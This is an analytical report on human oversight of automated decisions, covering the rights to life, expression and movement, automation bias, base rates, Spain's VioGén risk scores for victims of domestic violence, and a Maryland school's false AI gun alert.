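# Human review of automated decisions in policing, online media and surveillance

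## What is at stake and what human review means

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines a machine's output and has the power to change what follows from it. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely settles by producing a score, a match or a flag. Police forces use such software to estimate the danger to a victim of violence, identify faces in photographs and spot wanted people in crowds. Social media companies use it to decide which posts and accounts stay up, and border agencies use it to select passengers for checks. The organisation running the software often gives an assurance that a human makes the final decision. The value of that assurance depends on what the reviewer sees, how much time they have, what they are allowed to do and at what stage they become involved.

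### Three rights

A wrong output from an automated system can deprive someone of their life, their freedom of speech or their freedom of movement. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) and the Council of Europe's *European Convention on Human Rights* (1950) protect all three. A court in Strasbourg enforces the European Convention. The UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the Covenant, publishes "general comments" on how it interprets each article of the Covenant. Courts take these comments seriously but are not bound by them.

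Article 6 of the Covenant forbids arbitrary killing. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, interprets this to mean that police may use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may not use it to stop an escaping suspect who endangers nobody. The European Convention permits force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, make a lawful arrest, prevent an escape from custody or put down a riot. States must also take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life, and the committee lists victims of domestic violence among the people who need special protection. Software errors can therefore endanger life either by sending armed officers to an unarmed person after a false alarm or by leaving someone in danger without help because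 a risk score is too low.

Freedom of expression (Article 19 of the Covenant, Article 10 of the Convention) is easier to restrict. A restriction must be set out in law, pursue an aim on a closed list that includes the rights of others, national security and public order, and be necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) requires the state to show the threat "in specific and individualized fashion", with a direct and immediate connection between the words and the threat. A filter that removes posts because they resemble previously removed posts seems unlikely to meet that standard on its own.

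The Covenant binds states, not companies, so a platform that deletes a lawful post under its own terms of service does not itself breach the treaty. The committee holds that states must protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, but only so far as the right is "amenable to application between private persons". That qualification leaves much to ordinary legislation and the platforms' own rules.

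Freedom of movement overlaps with liberty of the person. Article 12 of the Covenant, like Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention, lets anyone lawfully in a country move freely within it and lets everyone leave any country. It gives foreigners no general right to enter a country. States may restrict movement by law for purposes such as national security. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) adds that states must choose the least intrusive means that works and give reasons.

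Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers confinement, which differs in degree from lesser restrictions on movement. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 35* (2014) counts both police custody and confinement to a restricted area of an airport as loss of liberty. An arrest that complies with domestic law can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate. The European Convention ordinarily requires "reasonable suspicion" before police arrest someone for an offence, which raises the question of how much suspicion a computer match supplies. Where a state gives private security staff powers of detention, it remains responsible for how they use those powers.

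### From data to an act

Many of these systems learn from examples. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, a primer for the Council of Europe, explain the method with a spam filter. Developers give the program many emails that people have already labelled as spam or not spam. The program adjusts its internal numbers until features of an email, such as the word "lottery", lead to the right label, and then applies the same pattern to new mail. The same method can produce a risk score from past cases of violence, labelled by whether the violence recurred, or a program that flags guns from labelled images. Face-matching software also turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Other systems apply fixed rules that a person wrote.

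An automated system usually produces a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it issues an alert. If a police force lowers its match threshold, it finds more of the people it wants and also more strangers who look like them. Somebody also has to decide what an alert leads to, such as a patrol, a stop or a deleted post. Sometimes the software takes that action itself.

In other cases, a person reads the software's output and then acts. The software has already selected and weighed the data, and its suggestion shapes which options the person considers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under this influence in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends that when staff lean heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation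 should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

### Four points at which a person can step in

At the earliest stage, people set the rules before the system runs. They choose its purpose, data, threshold and watchlist (the list of people it looks for), and decide what happens after an alert. Nobody examines an individual at this stage, but each choice affects everyone the system later checks.

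Review before the act means that a person checks the system's output before anyone is stopped, arrested, removed or refused. The EDPS considers oversight of the running system the most consequential kind, since a reviewer can still prevent the harm. It also takes a lot of staff time, because someone must look at every alert, and it slows down systems that organisations tend to buy for speed.

Review on complaint happens after the decision, when the affected person objects. It adds that person's own account, which the earlier reviewer often lacked. But it reaches only people who know about the decision and have the energy to fight it. Someone left without protection because of a low risk score may never learn that the score existed.

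A later audit examines many past decisions together and can find patterns that are not visible in any single case. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling a fixed share of the logs, for example 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Negative outcomes matter because a sample of alerts alone leaves out the people the system missed. An audit usually comes too late to help the people in the sample, and its value depends on whether anyone changes the rules afterwards.

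### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, and according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is the only psychological bias the Act names. Experiments have measured it in several professions. People defer partly because they trust a system that seems more expert than they are, and partly to protect themselves. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

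From 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used a tool called HART to grade suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may be so, but frequent agreement does not prove bias, because officers would also follow a tool that was usually right. A better measure would be how often they followed it when it was wrong, which the EDPS does not report.

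Rubber-stamping is formal human review that almost never changes the outcome. Both automation bias and management can cause it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims. Staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Even a sceptical reviewer would have struggled in these working conditions. The EDPS therefore adopts a list of conditions that covers much more than alertness: a reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real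 freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the job.

### Base rates: why most alerts can be wrong

The base rate is how often the thing a system is looking for occurs among the people it checks. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts.

Suppose that cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted. The system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990, or about 100 people. The operator receives about 109 alerts, of which 9, or about 8%, are right. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of innocent passers-by cause no alert, even though about 92% of the alerts are false. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were wanted, the same error rates would give 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, and about 90% of alerts would be right.

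Now put a reviewer between the alert and the stop.

| What the reviewer does | Wanted people stopped | Wrong people stopped | Share of stops that are right | Wanted people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| Rejects 2% of the false alerts | 9 | 98 | 8% | 1 |
| Rejects 90% of the false alerts | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1 |
| Rejects 90% of the false alerts and a third of the true ones | 6 | 10 | 38% | 4 |

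The reviewer who rejects 90% of the false alerts saves 90 people from a wrongful stop, but slightly more than half of the people officers stop are still the wrong ones. If the same reviewer also rejects three true alerts, officers miss four wanted people instead of one. Whether 90 fewer wrongful stops justify missing three more wanted people depends on who is on the watchlist, and the answer may differ between people with unpaid fines and murder suspects.

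The example also shows how to recognise a rubber stamp. A perfect reviewer would override 100 of the 109 alerts. A low override rate would be unremarkable if the system were nearly always right, but here it would mean that officers were stopping dozens of innocent people. A high rate does not prove that the review is good, since a reviewer who rejected every alert would be right 92% of the time but would miss all nine correct alerts.

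A stricter threshold might reduce false alerts as much as a reviewer does. Cutting wrongful flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would also bring false alerts down to about 10 without human review, though the system would probably miss more wanted people. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its designers have fixed it. Whether the invented system fails that test depends on how frequency is measured, since a perfect reviewer would have to step in on 92% of alerts but for only one in every thousand people scanned.

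### What makes a decision just and fair

Fairness here means, first, that false alerts and misses should be no more frequent in one group than in another. Suppose the crowd consists of two groups of about 50,000, and the system wrongly flags 0.05% of one and 0.15% of the other. The average is still 0.1%, but about 25 people in one group face a false alert and about 75 in the other. A reviewer who rejects 90% of false alerts in both groups reduces the number of people affected but leaves the ratio at three to one.

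Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites a 2016 finding by researchers that an algorithm for predicting reoffending often overstated the risk for black defendants and understated it for white ones. Human rights law forbids indirect discrimination, which means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages a protected group without objective justification. Unequal error rates are evidence of indirect discrimination but do not prove it, partly because there are rival measures of fairness. Even if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, error rates can differ when reoffending is more common in one group. Individuals can rarely detect any of this because they cannot see how the system treated other people, so an audit is needed.

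A person can experience a fair procedure directly. They learn the reasons for a decision and can answer them before someone with the power to decide differently. The Covenant requires police to tell people why they are being arrested at the time of arrest, and it normally lets foreigners lawfully in a country argue against their expulsion and have the case reviewed. "The computer matched your face" is a poor reason to give, since it leaves the person almost nothing to dispute except their own identity.

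Both treaties also guarantee an effective remedy for violations and an enforceable right to compensation for unlawful arrest. Remedies can restore much more in some cases than in others. A platform can put a post back, though perhaps too late for it to matter. The police can release a wrongly arrested person and pay them for the lost days. No remedy can do the same for someone who has died, so the right to life depends far more than the other two on rules set in advance and on review before the act.

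## Spain's risk scores for victims of domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after a first report. The interior ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2026, officers had made more than eight million assessments and were following more than 100,000 active cases, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it leaves a woman with little protection, and her next routine reassessment may be two or three months away.

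### From the interview to a score

The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025 along with new software, VioGén 2. A police officer, never the victim, fills in a form before the victim leaves the station. The officer should check the victim's account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and has up to 72 hours to finalise the form.

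The version that police adopted in 2019 has 35 risk indicators, including the use of a weapon, jealousy, addiction, threats of suicide and whether the woman has said she wants to leave. Each indicator present adds points, and the total determines the risk level.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, explains how the previous version calculated its scores. The developers followed the cases of 3,907 women who had reported violence in autumn 2015 until April 2016. They used 60% of the cases to work out how strongly each indicator was associated with a new attack, and the other 40% to test the result. They then gave extra weight to 13 indicators that they linked to homicide, such as death threats. The total could range from 0 to about 77. A score of up to 9.4 meant "no apreciado" (negligible) risk, up to 21.9 low risk, up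 to 34.7 medium risk, up to 45.3 high risk, and anything above that extreme risk.

The developers chose these cut-offs so that few cases would be missed below the first one, most grave cases would score medium or above, and the size of each group would match the resources available for protection. Because of that last aim, "low" partly reflects how many women the police could look after when the developers drew the line. Eticas concludes that the system gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford, so that funding cuts directly reduce women's chances of protection. That goes too far, because the ministry's rules state that the cut-offs do not change while the system is running.

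### What each level triggers

| Level | Main police duties | Next routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Contact numbers, advice on self-protection, calls or visits as resources allow | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Interview in person, occasional checks at her home, her work and her children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on his movements, request to prosecutors for electronic tracking | Within 7 days |
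| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive monitoring of him | Within 72 hours |

Each risk level adds to the duties of the levels below it. The biggest practical change is between low and medium, when police start to turn up without being called. At medium level and above, the first reassessment must take place within 15 days. Officers must fill in the original form again after a new complaint or a breach of a court order.

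### Officers can raise the level but not lower it

Under the 2025 rules, the officer makes the final decision but can only raise the risk level set by the software, not lower it. Officers can raise it at the first assessment or at later ones if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture. Eticas described the same rule in 2022. The rule makes sense because wrongly lowering the level could lead to a death, which is worse than the police time wasted by wrongly raising it.

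Officers have lowered the algorithm's risk rating in at least one case. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a judgment of 30 September 2020 in which Spain's National High Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect a woman. The algorithm had rated her at low risk, and officers lowered this to "no apreciado" (no risk detected) without making further enquiries.

This appears to be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband stabbed her to death near Seville in 2016, about a month after she went to the police. Accounts differ on the source of the mistake. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, attributes the negligible rating to a calculation error. A 2024 New York Times investigation, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted, also reports that VioGén itself produced the rating. If del Pozo Pérez is right, the human check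 made the outcome worse. A judge then refused Escarraman a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record, so a second person also failed to catch the error.

Although officers cannot lower a risk score, they can end police follow-up altogether by closing a low-risk case. They can do this if no court order is in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. They must first have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her after the court's decision.

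### The killing of Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid and beat her with one of the pieces. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer clicked through the 35 questions, and VioGén rated her at low risk. The police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent the night in custody and was free the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed Hemid, who was 32, to death and then killed himself.

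The New York Times investigation found gaps in the information behind Hemid's score. Neighbours had heard her screams but said police never interviewed them. Police also did not ask staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. The officers who fill in the form also review the result, so any fact they fail to collect is missing from both the score and the review.

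The case of Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, supports the same conclusion. VioGén repeatedly rated her at low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell everything to the police, some of whom she knew personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Fuller answers seem to have helped her more than anyone's review of the score.

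The low rating also affected what happened to Hemid afterwards. She won a restraining order within days, but her family and friends said that her husband largely ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him that the police would do nothing because of the low score. At the time, police reassessed low-risk cases every 60 days, and she died after about 50.

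According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025), a woman named Lina was assessed as being at medium risk. Three weeks later, before her 30-day follow-up was due, she died in a fire at her home in Benalmádena. Police arrested her former partner.

### The Eticas audit and the 95% figure

The ministry did not take up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential internal audit, so Eticas conducted an external one. Its researchers interviewed 31 women found through a network of survivors, surveyed seven lawyers and examined court data on 126 women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019, after an earlier police report.

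More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it right after an attack, while still in shock, and 35% never learned their risk level. Eticas acknowledges that the sample is too small to represent all victims. Women who joined a survivors' network may also differ from those who did not.

The analysis of killings is weaker than the interviews. Eticas did not have the women's scores, so it counted a case as a miss if the woman had no protection order, as was true of 71 of the 126 women. But judges grant those orders, and the score is only one thing they consider. The audit also claims that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children, but it again used protection orders in place of scores. Only 6 of the 21 childless women had orders, compared with 48 of the 100 mothers. The difference might be real, but the numbers are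 too small to rule out chance, and the data don't show how much of it came from the algorithm and how much from the judges.

The audit's most quoted figure is that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis, which is older than the current form, and did not measure it independently. Officials gave the New York Times a similar figure a decade later, though they may have been repeating the same study.

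The figure alone cannot establish automation bias, even if it is still accurate. As with Durham's HART tool, it would be more useful to know how often officers accepted a score that was too low. In the ministry's data, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm, so someone with perfect foresight would have raised far more than one score in twenty. But nobody has shown that the officers had enough information to identify these women. Eticas recommends that officers give written reasons whether they keep a score or raise it, which would at least leave a record to examine.

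### Death rates by risk level

According to the ministry, partners or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024, and 247 of those women had a VioGén assessment. The ministry declined to release their scores. The New York Times found scores for 98 women in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 of those scores (56%) were negligible or low.

It is fairer to compare death rates than numbers of deaths, because most women in the system are scored as negligible or low risk. In the government statistics that Eticas reproduces for 2015 to 2021, about 90% of active cases were at those two levels. If the score contained no information, about 88 of the 98 deaths should have been at those levels too.

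| | Negligible or low | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active cases | About 90% | About 10% |
| Deaths among the 98 reviewed | 55 | 43 |
| Estimated deaths per 10,000 women | About 2 | About 13 |

The last row is a rough estimate. It assumes that the 98 are typical of all 247 deaths, and that the 814,000 women in the ministry's count were spread across the risk levels in the same way as active cases. On those assumptions, men killed women at medium risk or above at about seven times the rate for the lower group, so women with higher scores seem to have been in greater danger.

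The true ratio could be quite different. Active cases show risk levels at a single moment, and many women probably start at medium and drop to low as weeks pass without an attack. If 30% of first assessments came out at medium or above, and the 98 scores were first assessments, the ratio would fall below two. Protection may have lowered the ratio, because women at higher levels received more of it and might otherwise have died more often. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of deaths and assessments at each risk level.

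Even if a score ranks women's risk correctly, most of the deaths can still occur in the group with the least protection because that group is so large. Moving the cut-off would not be a practical remedy. In 2021, about 9,000 active cases were rated medium risk or above, and police would have had to take on another 60,000 to give everyone else the same protection.

Homicide is also very hard to predict. VioGén has included a separate homicide scale since 2019, and its developers report that it flags 84% of homicide cases and correctly leaves 60% of the rest unflagged. About 30 in every 100,000 women in the system have been victims of homicide. If the scale performed equally well on all 100,000, it would flag about 25 of those 30 women, along with 40,000 others.

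### Madrid in 2026

The regional government of Madrid asked for an urgent review of VioGén in 2026, and one of its ministers said that the algorithms do not work. Infobae (2026) reports that partners or former partners killed eight women in the region in 2025. Four of the women were in the system, all rated low risk. The region had 12,851 active cases, of which 132, about 1%, were rated high or extreme risk.

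Four deaths are very little evidence. Nationally, about 85% of active cases were at the bottom levels in late 2024. If the score were worthless, the chance of all four deaths falling there would be about one in two. If 56% of deaths fall there, as in the national review, the chance would be about one in ten. This slightly favours the critics. The absence of deaths among the 132 women at the top is almost no evidence either way, because even if their death rate were ten times that of everyone else, fewer than one death would be expected every two years in a group that small.

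The region's other complaint, that it has about one protection officer for every 100 women, may matter more. An officer with that caseload has little time to question a score or to act on a higher one.

A risk score cannot help women unknown to the police, such as the four outside the system. Nationally, women outside the system make up three quarters of those killed. Under a procedure called Protocolo Cero, police can now open a case without a complaint from the victim. El País reports that such cases make up 25% to 30% of new ones.

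### The duty to protect life

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights set the main legal test for a state's duty to protect people from foreseeable killings. A state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes, and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police.

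In *Kurt v Austria* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber applied this test to domestic violence. A woman had reported her husband for beating and raping her and for threatening to kill their children. Police barred him from the family home but not from the children's school, where he shot their son three days later. The Grand Chamber found no violation, because the authorities could not have identified a real and immediate risk to the boy.

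The judgment nevertheless set a standard for assessing risk. The assessment must be autonomous, proactive and comprehensive, so police must ask questions and gather information themselves rather than rely on the victim's view alone. The authorities should also tell the victim the outcome. The court treated the judgment of well-trained officers as essential and said that standard checklists can help. Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the court's case law, reads this as encouragement to use such tools rather than a strict requirement. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* criticises the court for giving too little weight to Austria's failure to use them. A tool might not have saved the boy, though. According to the Austrian government, a victim support centre had carried out a standardised assessment and reached the same conclusion as the police.

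The expert body that monitors Europe's convention on violence against women cited VioGén to the court as an internationally recognised tool, but using it would not be enough to satisfy *Kurt*. An assessment is hardly proactive if officers fill in the form from an exhausted woman's answers and never speak to the neighbours. The 35% of Eticas's interviewees who never learned their risk level should also have been told it.

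### The ministry's defence and the current revision

The ministry's first defence is that the algorithm does not decide alone. Its rules state that the assessment does not rest only on the mathematics, that an officer makes the final decision, and that the system uses no machine learning. Officers may therefore overrule the algorithm, but the 95% figure, though old, suggests that they seldom do. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has properly studied how police and courts use the tool.

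The second defence is that VioGén works. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system, says there would be more killings without it. The fall is large, and some of it may well be due to the system.

But the figures don't measure how much the risk scores reduced repeat attacks, because Spain also changed its laws, courts and support services in these years. If more women began to report less severe violence, the share attacked again would have fallen even if the police had done nothing new. The figures also leave out unreported attacks. Withholding protection from some women as an experiment would be unethical, but researchers could compare women just above and just below a risk-score cut-off, who face similar danger and receive different protection. They would need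 the ministry's data, and López Ossorio fears that an external audit could compromise the women's security.

VioGén 2 removed the "no apreciado" level, partly because some women with that rating had later suffered serious attacks. Officers must also enter more information, and agencies can share it more easily, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The change of label has a limited effect, since women rated low risk still receive mainly advice and phone contact.

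The ministry planned to revise the questions in 2026, dropping indicators that no longer predict violence and adding ones for digital abuse, assaults during pregnancy, threats to kill children and attempted strangulation. López Ossorio calls strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence when a man has already been physically violent. Stefany González Escarraman's husband had choked her before she went to the police in 2016.

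## A false gun alert at a Maryland school

Spanish officers seldom depart from a VioGén score. In Baltimore County, Maryland, three reviewers correctly rejected an automated gun alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a lift home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos, and software connected to the school's cameras flagged something in his hand as a possible gun.

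### The route from camera to police

The Virginia company Omnilert makes the software, Gun Detect. It searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at every alert above a set threshold before passing it to the school. Omnilert says more than 600 schools use its technology.

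Under the rules in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the school system's safety department then either validate or cancel the alert. They call the police if they validate it, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

Two groups of people are supposed to check an image before any officer sets out, but the alert also goes straight to many people who have no part in the review. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the Kenwood incident and, The Baltimore Banner reports, found that 15 people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police department.

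### Nineteen minutes

The four students sued on 17 November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their allegations. The dispatch time below comes from their complaint, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. The last entry comes from PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*, and the other times come from the school system.

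| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert reaches school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |
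| About 7:26 | Officers find the Doritos bag in a bin |

Omnilert's monitoring team checked the image first and let it through. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports a company spokesperson's statement that the team had "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun. He blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still see a gun. Allen said the picture, which police showed him, looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general said the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. Omnilert has declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy, but the three reviewers who cancelled the alert were evidently not convinced that it showed a gun.

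If the monitoring team's job is to pass on anything that could be a gun, approving this image was not clearly a mistake. But then the school learns very little from their approval, and calling the alert "verified" is misleading. The students also allege that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. Unless ratings that high were very rare, this almost certainly did not mean a 90% chance of a gun, since fewer than 1% of the county's alerts required a call to the police, but a principal could easily read it that way.

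The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. She told investigators that she watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoke to the police, and noticed the cancellation only after hearing that officers had cleared the school grounds. The cancellation arrived as another text, which the inspector general noted someone zooming in on a phone could overlook.

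Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode the cancellation, but school officials say she did not know about it. The inspector general's account supports the school officials, although it relies partly on the principal's recollection. Whether she knew could affect her legal liability, but it matters less for how the county should redesign the process, because even a careful principal could miss a text message.

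The people who handled the alert after the reviewers had less information, or made less use of it. A possible gun in a camera image had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, says in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that all the officers had photographs of Allen holding the chips. The students allege that officers drew their guns without first examining the picture. The police said at the time that officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had.

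At least six police cars came. According to the complaint, officers ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained all four but searched only one. Either way, police detained three of the boys because they were standing near the person in the image.

### Why a cancellation has to bind everyone

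The alert could lead to a police response in two ways. The safety department could validate it and call the police, or anyone who had received it could contact an officer directly. The cancellation prevented only the first. The three reviewers had authority over the alert in Omnilert's system, but not over what the other recipients did with the picture.

Under that arrangement, the recipient who is most alarmed or least informed effectively makes the decision. Suppose that a dozen people besides the reviewers receive each alert, and that each of them acts on a cancelled one only once in 10,000 times. Over 2,500 cancelled alerts, they would make about three needless calls to the police. Sending alerts to more people increases the number of needless calls, even though it looks like extra human oversight. Review before the act works only if a single cancellation stops everyone else from using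 the same alert to send police.

The reviewers could mistakenly cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who sees a gun, or hears from a student who has seen one, should call the police at once even if the alert was cancelled, because that is new evidence. The principal at Kenwood had no new evidence when she sent the resource officer a screenshot from the alert that the reviewers had already rejected.

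*Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the students, proposes rules that would make a cancellation binding. The alert system would automatically log cancellations in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone. Nobody could reverse a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed. Officers would also learn when a call had started with an AI alert. These rules would probably have prevented the Kenwood response if the resource officer's call mentioned Omnilert. They would also require a reviewer to answer the phone in the evening, and the principal said she had tried to reach the safety staff.

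The inspector general recommends milder changes. The safety department would reconsider how many people receive alerts, and staff would use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everybody sees alerts in the same format. School executives and police would train on the protocols twice a year. Fewer recipients and a clearer display would make a missed cancellation less likely, but neither would stop somebody who had missed one from calling the police. The software could replace the picture in a cancelled alert with a cancellation notice, so that nobody could mistake the alert for an active one.

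WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. A rule that binds only school employees would therefore leave a gap, especially when two thirds of the recipients work for the police.

The district accepted the recommendations and said that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Staff told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because the district supplied no attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. Better training should help, but people must still remember the protocol when they believe there is a gunman at their school.

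### The lawsuit and the replies

The students are suing Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. Their claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using Gun Detect or any comparable system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

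They also allege that the principal and the resource officer joked about the incident by text afterwards. When the officer told the principal it had been a bag of chips, she allegedly answered "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". If the messages are genuine, they suggest that neither grasped how dangerous the false alarm had been, but they are weak evidence of what the principal knew at 7:17.

Omnilert's position has changed. Soon after the incident, a spokesperson said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent of schools defended it in similar terms. After the students sued, the company told WMAR-2 News that the events should not have happened and that it was truly sorry. It said school staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes, everyone who received the alert had been notified, and "a canceled alert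 must stay canceled".

That last principle is right, but Omnilert's statement leaves out its own monitoring team's approval of the image. It also treats sending a notice as enough, although the inspector general had found that the principal did not see hers in time. The company says it will respond to the complaint in court. The school system and the police declined to comment on the filing to WMAR-2 News, but a school spokesperson told TMZ that all the county's schools use Omnilert as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

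### The dispute about race

All four students are Black. The inspector general looked into complaints that the software targeted students of colour and found no bias, reasoning that it considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because a program given no information about race can still make more mistakes with one group, for example if it is worse at telling a hand from an object when the skin is darker. To test for that, investigators would have to compare false alerts across groups of students, and the Banner's account of the findings mentions no such comparison.

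The finding also covers only the software. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects the software and has separately questioned whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white. Engel answered "Probably not" to a similar question. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy organisation, placed the incident among biased actions that school administrators take in the name of safety.

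A missed text message could have misled the principal regardless of the student's race. But it does not explain why she still feared a gun after enlarging an image that three colleagues had dismissed, or why officers who had the photograph drew their weapons. People who expect danger are more likely to see it, and race may affect that expectation. One incident cannot settle whether race played a part, but the county could learn more by comparing how principals and police handled other false alerts involving white and Black students.

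The students' fear that they could have died is reasonable. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, they allege that a departing officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". In WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, one of their mothers said that staying put had saved the students' lives. Allen went into therapy and now avoids the benches where police apprehended him.

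### False alerts and missed guns

The inspector general counted about 9,500 cameras in the county's system and thousands of alerts since 2023. The students' lawyers describe the finding that fewer than 1% of alerts needed police as a false positive rate of more than 99%, which is not quite the same, because an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct and still need no response. Some alerts that do bring police are also false. In a 2025 case listed in the AI Incident Database, staff at Parkville High, another school in the county, moved students after an AI system reported a possible gun, and police found no threat.

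Engel says that the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over its 165 schools, that would be about one per school every two weeks, which is unsurprising for a system that scans thousands of camera feeds for something as rare as a gun. A county councilman said in a joint statement that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the statement gives no details.

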